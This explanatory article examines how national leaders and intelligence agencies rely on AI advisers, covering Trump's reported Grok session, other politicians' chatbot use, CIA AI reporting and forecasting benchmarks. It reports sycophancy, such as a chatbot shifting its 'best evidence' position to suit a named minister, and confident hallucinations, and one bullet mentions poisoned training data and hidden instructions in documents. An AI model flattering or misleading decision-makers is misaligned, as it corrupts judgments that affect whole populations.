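# Dependence of national leaders on AI strategic advisers

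## What does it mean for a leader to depend on an AI adviser?

Presidents, prime ministers and the officials who brief them have begun to ask AI systems what a rival government intends, how it would respond to a move, and which of several moves looks best. An AI adviser is any AI system whose assessments or recommendations reach a leader, directly or through staff and intelligence reports. The study of such advisers combines the old political question of how rulers handle experts they cannot check with newer research on how people treat advice from machines.

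According to TIME magazine, Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, during a meeting with Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025. At one point he asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. El Español's *Trump preguntó a Grok, la IA de Musk, un mes antes* (2026) reports that Grok described Maduro as a deeply unpopular dictator and answered that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his fall. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January, some Venezuelans did celebrate, and Trump came away impressed. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. TIME did not report that Grok recommended it.

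Grok runs on a large language model (LLM, or "model" for short), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents. In training, developers have the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of a passage and adjust its internal numbers when the prediction is wrong. A later stage rewards answers that human raters like. The trained model answers a question by building a probable reply one fragment at a time, and a false reply reads as fluently as a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace these confident falsehoods partly to statistics and partly to the way developers grade their systems. The statistical problem is that a model will make errors where nothing in the training text distinguishes a fact from a plausible error. The grading problem arises when a test gives one point for a right answer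 and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If the test also deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would average minus 0.6, and "I don't know" would score higher. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of existing tests.

Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and a model trained on their preferences learns to sound sure. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, which is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) offers some contrary evidence, citing findings that larger models are reasonably good at estimating their own chance of being right on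 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But a leader who asks how a foreign public will react to the arrest of its president is asking an open-ended question whose answer nobody yet knows.

### Use, reliance, dependence, delegation

People use "relying on AI" to describe several relationships. We can distinguish them fairly well by asking what would change if someone switched the system off tomorrow.

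| Term | Meaning | After the switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The leader or the staff consult the system. | Perhaps nothing changes, apart from some lost time. |
| Reliance | The system's output changes a belief or a decision. | Some beliefs or decisions come out differently, though people can still reach them by other means. |
| Dependence | The leader could not end the reliance without a serious loss in the ability to decide. | Assessments arrive late, thin or not at all, because nobody left in the building can produce them. |
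| Delegation | The system's output settles the matter without a person deciding the case. | Decisions of that kind stop until a person takes them up again. |

Dependence does not always increase with delegation, so the table is not a ranking from least to most dependent. A foreign ministry that lets a system decide which routine cables deserve a reply, but could easily take the job back, has delegated with hardly any dependence. A president could personally make every decision in a crisis and still be wholly dependent, because every estimate and option came from a model. Whether that president holds real authority, meaning effective control over what is decided, or only the formal right to decide is a separate question. Dependence also varies with the time available: an office that could replace a system within a year, but not within the week a crisis allows, is dependent in that crisis.

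In the Oval Office case, the switch-off test shows no sign of dependence on Grok. According to El Español, Trump had watched special forces exercises the previous June that amounted to training for an assault on Maduro's bunker. The idea was therefore some months older than the conversation, and the operation could well have gone ahead without Grok, though Trump might have been less confident of a warm reception. Grok was certainly used and possibly relied on.

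It is hard to tell how much a leader's decision depended on an adviser, because nobody can rerun the decision with the adviser removed. Most research on reliance gives people tasks with a known answer and counts how often they follow the machine when it is wrong. This method fails for questions such as whether to back down in a border dispute. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary people's personal questions, instead uses the wording of a request to judge whether the user is handing over the judgment or asking for help in reaching one. It sorts requests into four pairs, and in its terms the first request in each pair treats the model as an oracle: asking what someone's behaviour means, or for several things it might mean; asking for a verdict, or for the considerations on each side; asking what to do, or for a range of approaches; and having the model write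 a message from nothing, or revise a draft that already contains the substance.

The scheme applies easily to statecraft. "Will they retaliate?" is an oracle question, but "What would make them retaliate, and what would hold them back?" is not. Trump's reported question about the Venezuelans looks like an oracle question, since it was a plain request for a forecast.

The measure captures how people ask but not what they do with the answer, and a leader may demand a verdict and then ignore it. It is still better than asking people how they use models. Of the 52 people who gave Cheng and colleagues their chat histories, only 12 correctly named the role in which they used models most, and those who were wrong tended to underestimate oracle use. These people were not heads of government, but a leader's own assurance that the chatbot is "just for background" is probably unreliable too.

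### How the advice arrives

A leader can receive advice from a chatbot without using one. AI advice can reach a leader by four routes, which differ most in whether the leader knows that AI was involved.

A leader who talks directly to an AI adviser knows that the advice comes from an AI, but may not know which version of the model produced it, what standing instructions the supplier had given the model, or whether wording the question slightly differently would have produced a different forecast. There is also no analyst in between to catch an error.

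A model's role is harder to see in a staff memo. An aide with an hour to write two pages on a neighbour's likely response to new tariffs may have a model tidy the prose or supply the argument. The finished memo looks the same either way, so the leader learns of the model's role only if the aide discloses it. In an October letter to Trump, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) said that prompts written by his staff and advisers were presidential records, as were his own. If the White House keeps these prompts, someone could at least work out afterwards which sentences began as a model's output.

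AI-assisted intelligence reporting puts more people between the model and the leader. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, examined such reporting for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. They use the term "AI-enriched intelligence" for any insight that analysts derive, wholly or partly, from machine learning or generative AI. In their simplified picture, intelligence work has four functions: setting requirements, collecting information, analysing and assessing it, and passing the result to decision-makers. AI can assist with collection, for instance by translating or filtering intercepted material, or with analysis, by helping to make sense of it. In either case, analysts remain responsible for weighing the output against their other information and for stating its limits.

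A leader receives finished intelligence, an assessment that has passed through analysis and review, and may not be told that a model contributed to it. Hughes and colleagues recommended that the British assessment profession write guidance on the threshold for disclosing the use of AI in reports, along with standard wording for the caveats. If every use were disclosed, the label would soon mean very little, because it would apply equally to a translation tool and a model that inferred an adversary's motives. The officials they studied made roughly this distinction, with more confidence in AI that identifies events than in AI that explains causes. They also trusted a finding more when a conventional source corroborated it.

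Review does not always come in time. The House Democrats' letter cites reports that the American military was preparing to intercept a Chinese vessel, on intelligence that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme, when officials discovered that the intelligence report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo.

The remaining route is a system that generates options and ranks them. The leader, or at least the staff, will usually know that software produced the list. They will find it harder to see which options the system left out and what weights determined the ranking. El Español reports that the Pentagon's head of AI said the department used a government version of Grok in the war with Iran to support deploying forces and selecting targets. That support could have been a ranked list or something much simpler, and the statement does not show that any such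 list went to the president.

In practice the routes will overlap. An agency's report may contain a model's inference, an aide may use a model to summarize the report, and an options system may take the summary as input. The leader then sees three apparent confirmations that could all trace back to one output.

### Rulers and experts before AI

Even before AI, leaders mostly could not check their advisers. The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy*, part of his early twentieth-century treatise *Economy and Society*, that the political "master" is always a "dilettante facing the expert" when dealing with trained officials. He applied this to any master, whether a voting public, a parliament, an elected president or a hereditary monarch. Officials widen the gap by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret, sometimes for good reason, as in diplomacy, and often to protect their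 own position.

Weber argued that an absolute monarch may be worse off than any other ruler. Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. A constitutional king could often do better because some criticism of the administration was public and he could learn from it. An absolute ruler had to rely on the bureaucracy's own account of what it was doing.

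Rulers found ways to limit their dependence on expert officials. A monarch could replace an inconvenient official with one of the many ambitious juniors waiting for promotion. He could also convene a council, where specialists submitted papers, criticised one another and voted in his presence. This kept "one expert in check by others" and gave him a fuller picture than any of them would have given him alone. The procedure was cumbersome, and Weber thought it fell out of use once rulers came to value quick and unambiguous decisions more than thorough preparation.

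Weber also distinguished being indispensable from being powerful. If indispensability brought power, he pointed out, slaves would have ruled every economy that ran on their labour. So a leader can depend heavily on an adviser and remain in charge. Whether he stays in charge depends partly on whether he has rival sources of advice and can dismiss the adviser, and AI advisers differ most from officials in these respects.

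### What changes when the expert is a model

A council works because its members have different knowledge and make different mistakes. But the foreign ministry, the defence ministry, the intelligence agency and the leader's own office can all use the same supplier's model. The leader may then receive four papers that appear independent but come from a single source. Like Frederick, the leader would depend on one apparatus for information, but would believe that several had been heard.

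The threat of dismissal is also much weaker against an AI adviser, because a model has no career to lose and no rival waiting for its post. Its supplier can lose a contract, but a bad forecast about a foreign government costs the supplier money only if someone notices the error, and in foreign affairs the proof may take years or never come. This weakens the incentive Weber saw in business, where he thought firms knew their own affairs better than officials did because miscalculations cost them money. Weber also thought that a secret was safer in a company's books than in a public authority's files, and such secrecy can make it harder for a government to learn how its adviser was built.

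An AI adviser is also available at any hour, while officials sleep, travel, and ask for another day to check. Cheng and colleagues compare models with old oracles, which were hard to reach and gave ambiguous replies that the person asking had to interpret. A model gives a specific and confident answer to a typed question. This is a real benefit in a fast crisis, but it also removes the delays in which somebody might have raised an objection.

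An AI adviser's reasoning is also opaque. Hughes and colleagues list this among the main difficulties for analysts, who may be unable to establish how a system reached its conclusion. An ambassador's reasoning cannot be inspected directly either, but he can name his sources, and after fifteen years his colleagues know on which subjects he is unreliable. A model will give reasons on request, but they may not describe the computation that produced its answer.

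An AI adviser has no good counterpart to that fifteen-year record, because suppliers replace their models so often. A leader who learned to discount the old version's optimism about ceasefires may keep doing so when the new version doesn't have that fault, and may miss a different fault that it does have.

AI advisers have some advantages over human ones. Staff can put the same question to a model a thousand times, vary the wording, and score the answers against past crises whose outcomes are known, which would be impractical with a foreign minister. Models can also read far more than any team of analysts. Hughes and colleagues even argue that refusing to use AI risks breaching the British standard of comprehensive coverage, since analysts would miss patterns in material they had no time to read. Depending on a well-tested adviser might be reasonable if it leads to better judgments, as depending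 on a good civil service usually is, but it becomes dangerous when the leader cannot tell whether the judgments are better.

Dependence on an AI adviser creates at least three dangers. First, leaders and their staff may approve outputs that no one has evaluated. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without looking for any, makes this more likely. Second, an adviser's errors or interests may come to shape what a leader believes while the leader has no independent way to notice. This is called epistemic capture. Third, rival governments that consult similar models may make correlated errors, misjudging a crisis at the same time more often than they would with independent advisers.

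## How much do leaders and intelligence agencies already use AI for advice?

Heads of government in at least three countries have asked chatbots questions while in office, by their own account or a witness's, and the CIA says it has used AI to generate an intelligence report. It is much harder to establish whether any of this changed a decision. The evidence is mostly interviews, officials' speeches and one anonymous account of a private meeting, and the people supplying it have reasons to exaggerate or play down AI's role. For example, a deputy director who wants support for modernisation will tend to overstate its progress, and a ministry answering a records request has reason to understate it.

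### Trump's session with Grok

All later coverage of Trump and Grok depends on Cortellessa's *What Trump Has Built* (2026), a TIME profile whose source for the exchange was one official who attended the meeting. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026), a blog summary of the profile, notes that TIME printed no response about the exchange from the White House, Musk or xAI. Nobody has published a transcript, though House Democrats have asked for the records. The public therefore has the gist of one question and one answer out of several hours, and doesn't know how Trump worded the question.

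Trump also asked Grok about his presidency and his legacy while the owner of the company that makes Grok was in the room. This sounds more like a product demonstration that caught the president's interest than a briefing. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on boats he said were smuggling drugs, and officials were planning for a transition in Venezuela after Maduro, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg's *След тайна среща с Мъск*.

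News outlets drew different conclusions from the same few sentences. The Daily Beast's headline, *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*, implies that Grok persuaded Trump, while Dnes.bg says TIME suggested that it may have. Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026) left the question in its title open. According to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats*, Euronews found that the reporting raises the possibility of influence without establishing it, and the evidence supports nothing stronger.

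Grok's forecast of celebrations was a safe one, because many people are almost certain to celebrate when a deeply unpopular ruler falls. The street parties were therefore little evidence of good judgment. It was harder to predict what would happen afterwards. The Daily Beast notes that Venezuelans have still had no free election and that the United States continues to dominate the country. Yet officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

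That impression may influence later decisions more than the answer influenced this one. According to the Russian-language outlet RTVI's *Трамп перед захватом Мадуро встретился с Маском и советовался с Grok*, Cortellessa thinks the January operation convinced Trump that daring pays off where caution has failed, and that the attack on Iran then showed how quickly such confidence becomes arrogance. Cortellessa is writing about the raid's success, not the chatbot. But a president who partly credits a chatbot for a success has a reason to consult it again, and an easy forecast that came true is a poor basis for trusting it with a harder one.

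### Kristersson, Lee and Wildberger

Other politicians have described their own habits, which is better evidence of use. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat "quite often", if only for a second opinion. Min quotes two examples of his questions in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* He asked what others had done, and whether his government should think the complete opposite. In Cheng and colleagues' scheme, these are mostly requests for material to think with. Neither question left the judgment to the AI in the way Trump's request for a forecast did.

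Critics in Sweden objected that voters had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT. Technology experts worried that he might base decisions on false information and that sensitive material could end up in an American company's training data. His press secretary, Tom Samuelsson, answered that nothing security-sensitive went into the chatbot and that Kristersson used it as a sounding board. That may well be true, but a prime minister's questions can reveal what he is considering even when each one is harmless. The only evidence of how much the tools influence him is his own description of how he uses them, and the people Cheng and colleagues studied tended to underestimate how often they asked for verdicts.

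South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, used a chatbot to defend himself against critics who said that inviting officials from two investigative bodies to a cabinet meeting could undermine those bodies' independence. Lee replied on X that he had checked with Google's Gemini, and the post caused an outcry, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. He seems to have wanted support for a position he already held, so "advice" may be the wrong word. This is arguably a worse habit than Kristersson's, because a model that tends to agree with its users is an unreliable way to check whether their critics are right, and a president who cites it in public is asking citizens to accept it as a neutral authority.

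The Business Times also reports that, before taking office, Lee said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis. Taken literally, this is a stronger claim of reliance than either Trump or Kristersson has made. But Lee was talking about research rather than decisions, and he did not yet have a president's staff to ask.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he uses chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thinking. When AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, filed a freedom-of-information request about this, it was told that Wildberger does not use chatbots "in his capacity as Digital Minister" (*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*). Both statements could be true if he uses a private account, or if the ministry counts only formal business as official use. But the distinction matters little for understanding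 what shapes German digital policy, because a minister who works out his view of a bill with a chatbot brings that view to his official work. One to two hours a day is probably also more time than he spends with most of his human advisers.

### Staff work

Aides and civil servants probably get far more advice from AI than ministers do, and the public knows very little about what they ask. AlgorithmWatch made inquiries in Germany, Britain and Switzerland and mostly got no reply. The German research ministry said that its minister, Dorothee Bär, did not use chatbots in her official capacity. The Chancellery had left a request unanswered since January, although the chancellor has praised chatbots for helping him in his work. The German government answered questions in parliament by referring to existing documents and to an AI competence centre that it had not finished setting up. The Swiss government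 has not reported on one of the main federal chatbot projects, though the Swiss press has.

British journalists did better at first, but officials blocked their later requests. Min recounts an early disclosure in which New Scientist revealed what Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, a rare view of a minister's prompts. He asked why British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience. The podcast question is trivial, but the answer to the first could affect policy, because a minister's explanation for slow adoption largely determines which remedies he will consider. Nothing shows that Kyle acted on the reply.

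AlgorithmWatch also tested how chatbots might respond when officials use them for policy work. Guidance for officials sometimes recommends giving the model context, such as which minister they are briefing. In the tests, such details could change the answers substantially. In some cases, changing only the minister's name reversed the position that the chatbot presented as resting on the best available evidence. The summary of the tests gives no rate, so they don't show that this happens often. But a staff memo contains the model's conclusion without the prompt, so a minister could read that the evidence favours her preferred policy without knowing that the aide's mention of her name had helped to produce that finding.

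Figures on government access to AI are easier to find than figures on its use for advice. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to the entire American federal workforce for a year at a nominal price of $1. By OpenAI's own account, public servants in a Pennsylvania pilot saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. The European Commission has had its own drafting and summarising tool, GPT@EC, since 2024. Use of Grok is less even across the American civil service. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, the health department, the Treasury and the federal personnel office use it to varying degrees, and the agriculture department is sponsoring its application for a high-level security authorisation, but elsewhere it has struggled to attract users.

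These numbers measure how many people could ask a model for advice. An official who uses ChatGPT to shorten an email and one who uses it to predict how a trading partner will respond to a tariff each count as one user.

### The CIA's first AI-generated report

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said on 9 April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He was speaking at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

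Other outlets described the report in stronger terms. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which follows an article in Politico, uses the phrase "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human was involved in the writing. Ellis's statement, as Defense One reports it, doesn't show whether an analyst chose the subject, supplied the sources, and checked the text before signing it off, or whether a system did all of this and no one read the report before it went out.

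Defense One and Semafor don't identify the report's subject or readers either. An intelligence report can be anything from a summary of foreign press coverage to a judgment on whether a government is preparing for war. A report that really involved no human would count as finished intelligence only if software had also reviewed it. The CIA appears to have shown that it can automate at least one kind of report, but there is no public evidence that a president has read one.

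Ellis's plans may matter more than the report. He expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards of analysis, and flag trends for analysts to examine, but he said they "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Within a decade, he said, officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

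Having AI draft key judgments seems to conflict with that reassurance. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, usually placed at the top, and may be the only part a busy leader reads. An analyst can reject the model's draft, but has to start from its conclusion and find a reason to depart from it. Ellis may have meant only that the software will improve the wording of an analyst's conclusions, but if the model proposes the conclusions, it is doing a good part of the thinking.

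The CIA wants to adopt AI quickly. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. Ratcliffe is right that no approach is risk-free, but the agency can correct course only if someone notices the error, and it will notice a mistranslated cable much sooner than a mistaken estimate of a foreign leader's intentions.

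### Tools that analysts already use

The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarize large volumes of open-source material, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication. Open-source material is information anyone can lawfully obtain, such as news and social media. Analysts can read the summaries and ask a chatbot further questions. A leader who receives an assessment based on those summaries is getting AI-assisted advice, though perhaps two or three steps removed from the AI.

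AI is more deeply established at the collection stage. The same piece describes how the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, uses a programme to identify speakers and translate from more than 90 languages. Analysts can then sort through millions of intercepts and focus on the few that seem relevant. Software is also taking over much of the work of watching drone and surveillance video. Although these tools don't make recommendations, they affect which facts a recommendation can draw on, because an analyst is unlikely to look at an intercept that the software ranked as irrelevant.

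The Cipher Brief piece also contains the strongest claim about leaders in the evidence covered here, that some AI-generated products go to "senior policymakers with minimal human involvement". It doesn't name the products or the policymakers. The sentence appears in a passage about imagery, so the products may be annotated satellite pictures rather than assessments of what a government intends. Pictures would be less worrying, because a leader's staff can have someone recheck whether a picture shows a missile launcher.

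The piece imagines an ambassador who has 30 minutes before a meeting with a foreign counterpart. She asks an analytic system for the current threat picture, tests one of her assumptions against other scenarios and receives a validated assessment. According to the author, elements of this exist today. Such a system would combine the direct conversation with the intelligence report, and it is hard to see who would validate the assessment in half an hour. Analysts are still working out how to cite AI-assisted findings, how much confidence to attach to them and which standards should apply when they enter finished intelligence.

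The report that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo shows that AI-assisted reporting can reach the people who plan operations before anyone catches a serious error. One known case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and agencies have good reason to keep any others secret.

### Options and targets in war

The best evidence of AI systems generating or ranking options comes from armed forces, although these options concern targets and troop movements more than strategy. The clearest case is the Pentagon's use of Grok in the war with Iran, which the Pentagon's head of AI acknowledged in June, according to the Romanian outlet Știrile ProTV. According to the Cipher Brief piece, that campaign involved roughly 13,000 targets in 38 days, and AI combined targeting data from across the battlefield. That is about 340 targets a day, and nobody outside the military knows how long a person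 spent on each.

Reports have also raised the question of whether excessive reliance on AI contributed to an American strike on an Iranian school that killed more than 100 children. The Korea Times cautions that the episode does not establish a role for Grok. AI may have played a part, but this is not a proven case of bad AI advice.

The American military also used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, during the Venezuelan raid that captured Maduro, the Wall Street Journal reported in February, according to Dnes.bg, which adds that the model's exact role remains unclear. It could have been summarising intelligence or interpreting satellite images. The Oval Office conversation, which got most of the attention, may have been the less consequential use of AI. Software that sorts intelligence for the people planning a raid can affect what they believe about a guarded building or an escape route,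 and therefore whether the raid looks feasible when they brief the president.

### Britain, Russia and China

The public record is mostly about the United States because American officials give speeches, leak to magazines and receive letters from Congress. This doesn't show that the US government uses AI advice more than other governments do.

Semafor reports that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was using AI in 2024, but gives no detail. The study by Hughes and colleagues shows that British officials were thinking that year about how to present AI-assisted findings to ministers, but it does not show how many such findings ministers had seen.

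The evidence from Russia is about what experts recommend. In May 2026 the state news agency RIA Novosti published an expert report on AI in strategic policy, most of which resembles what British or American experts might write. The report recommends using AI to process large amounts of data, spot weak signals, compare scenarios and test assumptions. It says AI cannot yet be the decision-maker on escalation, the use of force or irreversible steps.

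The report gives five reasons for caution:

- Data from peacetime cannot stand in for data from a real crisis.
- Neural networks are opaque, which makes outside checks difficult.
- People short of time look less for contrary evidence and accept a machine's recommendation too readily.
- Adversaries can corrupt the training data, or hide instructions in a document that the model will read.
- Foreign hardware, cloud services and software leave a state's decisions exposed to outsiders.

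The Russian state has already acted on that last point. A list of presidential instructions from 2026 gives priority to domestic generative models in public administration and critical infrastructure. The government also said in 2025 that it had introduced a model to monitor national projects and state programmes. The report says human control must mean more than signing the machine's conclusion, and that a named official should have the right to reject a recommendation and a way to check it without a machine. This is a good standard, but its publication does not show that anyone in the Kremlin follows it, or that Russian leaders consult AI systems at all.

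Штрыкова and Фёдоров (2026) write in a Russian review article, *Искусственный интеллект как фактор трансформации международных отношений*, that several countries already actively use AI in foreign-policy planning, crisis modelling and preparation for negotiations. They reviewed expert publications rather than government records, so their claim is only as reliable as those publications.

Some of the best evidence on China is probably secret. Ellis said that the CIA had doubled its foreign intelligence reporting on technology, including how China and other adversaries use advanced AI. American leaders may therefore know a fair amount about how their Chinese counterparts use AI for advice, but outside researchers don't have access to that intelligence.

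### Does any of this amount to dependence?

The table sorts the main cases by the route the advice took and the quality of the evidence. "Curiosity" means that a person tried the system but there is no sign that they used it regularly.

| Case | Route | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and Grok | Direct conversation | One anonymous witness, through Cortellessa | Curiosity, with reliance possible |
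| Kristersson | Direct conversation | His own statement | Routine use |
| Lee and Gemini | Direct conversation | His own public post | Use in defence of a position |
| Wildberger | Direct conversation | His own remark, against an official denial | Routine use, on whatever account |
| Memos by aides | Staff memo | Almost none for any particular memo | Probably common, but unmeasured |
| CIA's AI-generated report | Intelligence reporting | Ellis's speech | A first instance, readers unknown |
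| OSIRIS | Intelligence reporting | An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief | An analysts' tool in operation |
| Grok in the Iran war | Generated options | Statement by the Pentagon's head of AI | Military use, with no known link to the president's decisions |

None of the leaders meets the definition of dependence. Without chatbots, Kristersson could still have gotten second opinions from his cabinet office, the foreign ministry and his party. Wildberger comes closest, because someone who structures his thinking with a tool for an hour or two every day might find it hard to stop, though that wouldn't mean he had lost the ability to decide without it.

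An intelligence agency that intercepts millions of messages in more than 90 languages could hardly hire enough linguists to replace its software, and certainly not within a week. If translation and sorting stopped during a crisis, the leader would lose much of the information behind the decision. This could reasonably count as dependence on AI for collecting information, but hardly for advice, since people still draw the conclusions. That distinction would no longer hold if analysts stopped writing the key judgments themselves.

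The American government has already run something close to a test of working without one of its AI suppliers. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic declined to ease restrictions on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary designated its products a supply-chain risk, Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase them out, and the company went to court. In his April speech, Ellis said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI and that it wanted to spread its work across several suppliers, though he did not name Anthropic.

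Having several suppliers protects the agency against losing any one of them. It does much less to preserve the ability to work without AI, and may even weaken it, because an agency that can always replace one model with another has little reason to keep its analysts practiced at working unaided. Once AI co-workers are in every analytic platform, the agency could test this ability by having a team write an assessment without them, on a crisis timetable, and seeing how late and how superficial it was.

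## How good is AI at assessing foreign affairs and recommending action?

Losing an AI adviser in the middle of a crisis would matter only if its advice was better than what people could produce without it, and that depends on the task. Trump's question about how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture called for a forecast. Asking whether Maduro's generals would fight for him would have required judging an opponent's intentions, and asking whether to send the troops would have required a recommendation. Researchers have tested AI forecasts against many real events, but they have tested AI judgments of intentions mostly in games. They have studied recommendations mostly by measuring which way they lean, because no one has a set of correct foreign policy decisions to compare them with.

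### Forecasting events

Researchers often measure forecasting accuracy with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an adviser gives an 80% chance that a ceasefire will last the month, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it lasts and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it collapses. If the adviser says 80% about ten ceasefires and eight of them last, the average score is 0.16. Someone who said 100% every time would average 0.20, and someone who said 50% every time would average 0.25. Forecasters therefore score better on average by giving their honest probabilities than by overstating their confidence or staying near 50%.

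The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with one of the best records in forecasting tournaments. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

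The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that puts new questions to AI systems and scores the answers as events unfold. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The other half comes from "market" questions, which are taken from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. In October 2025 the best model in the sample, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The gap is roughly the difference between assigning a 68% and a 72% probability to every outcome that occurred. The institute expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026.

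In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. It scored behind the superforecasters, but if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would put it at least that far behind about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. The institute calls parity "likely" because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first AI to do so.

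Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from a single exercise in 2024. People and machines answered different questions, and although the institute adjusts for their difficulty, it agrees that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters worked under severe time limits and without teams, although research suggests that they do best in teams. The human baseline also includes few of the questions that matter most. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's published data, it includes 57 resolved market questions, which together count as much as 521 dataset questions. In April the superforecasters still led on market questions by 0.039 to 0.059, so AI closed a large gap in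 three months. Some of that is probably real progress, but it's hard to say how much.

Some models also copied market forecasts. When ForecastBench gave GPT-4.5 the current market forecasts, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and 26 of its 122 forecasts were identical. Copying an accurate market is a sensible way to score well, but a model advising a president on a secret negotiation would have no market forecast to copy.

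Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of the old baseline by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In early 2026, ten professional forecasters and a field of bots answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The team of leading bots scored −1.25 against the human team, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means the humans did better. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. But nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot in early 2026.

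On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered such things as the price of Brent crude, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and new limits on data centres. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, Hindustan Times reports. Any foreign ministry could afford that. But the people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and the questions only cover events up to about four months ahead. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares such results to exhibitions.

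A leader who opens a chatbot is using an ordinary model, not one of these specialised systems. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which give an ordinary model a news search and a standard prompt. Only one of them, running GPT-5.1, made the top 20 of 173 in early 2026, and none made the top ten. The gap may be short-lived, as Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary models are about six months behind specialised ones. Governments can also buy specialised systems, and the forecasting company Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

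### Trends that break

Crises often begin with rapid growth in refugee numbers, casualties or prices, for example, and end when a ceasefire or a new policy stops that growth. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models are worse at forecasting data that follow this pattern.

Each model gave a range instead of a single probability: a middle estimate, two low ones and two high ones. The scoring measure in effect takes the Brier score at every possible threshold and adds the results. The cleanest test used 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. The models saw 60 steps of the rise as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. More capable models tended to forecast worse. The rank correlation between general capability and accuracy was −0.62, on a scale from −1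 (the more capable model always forecasts worse) to +1 (it always forecasts better). In a comparison series that grew in a straight line before a similar crash, the correlation was +0.61. So more capable models do worse because of the combination of accelerating growth and a crash.

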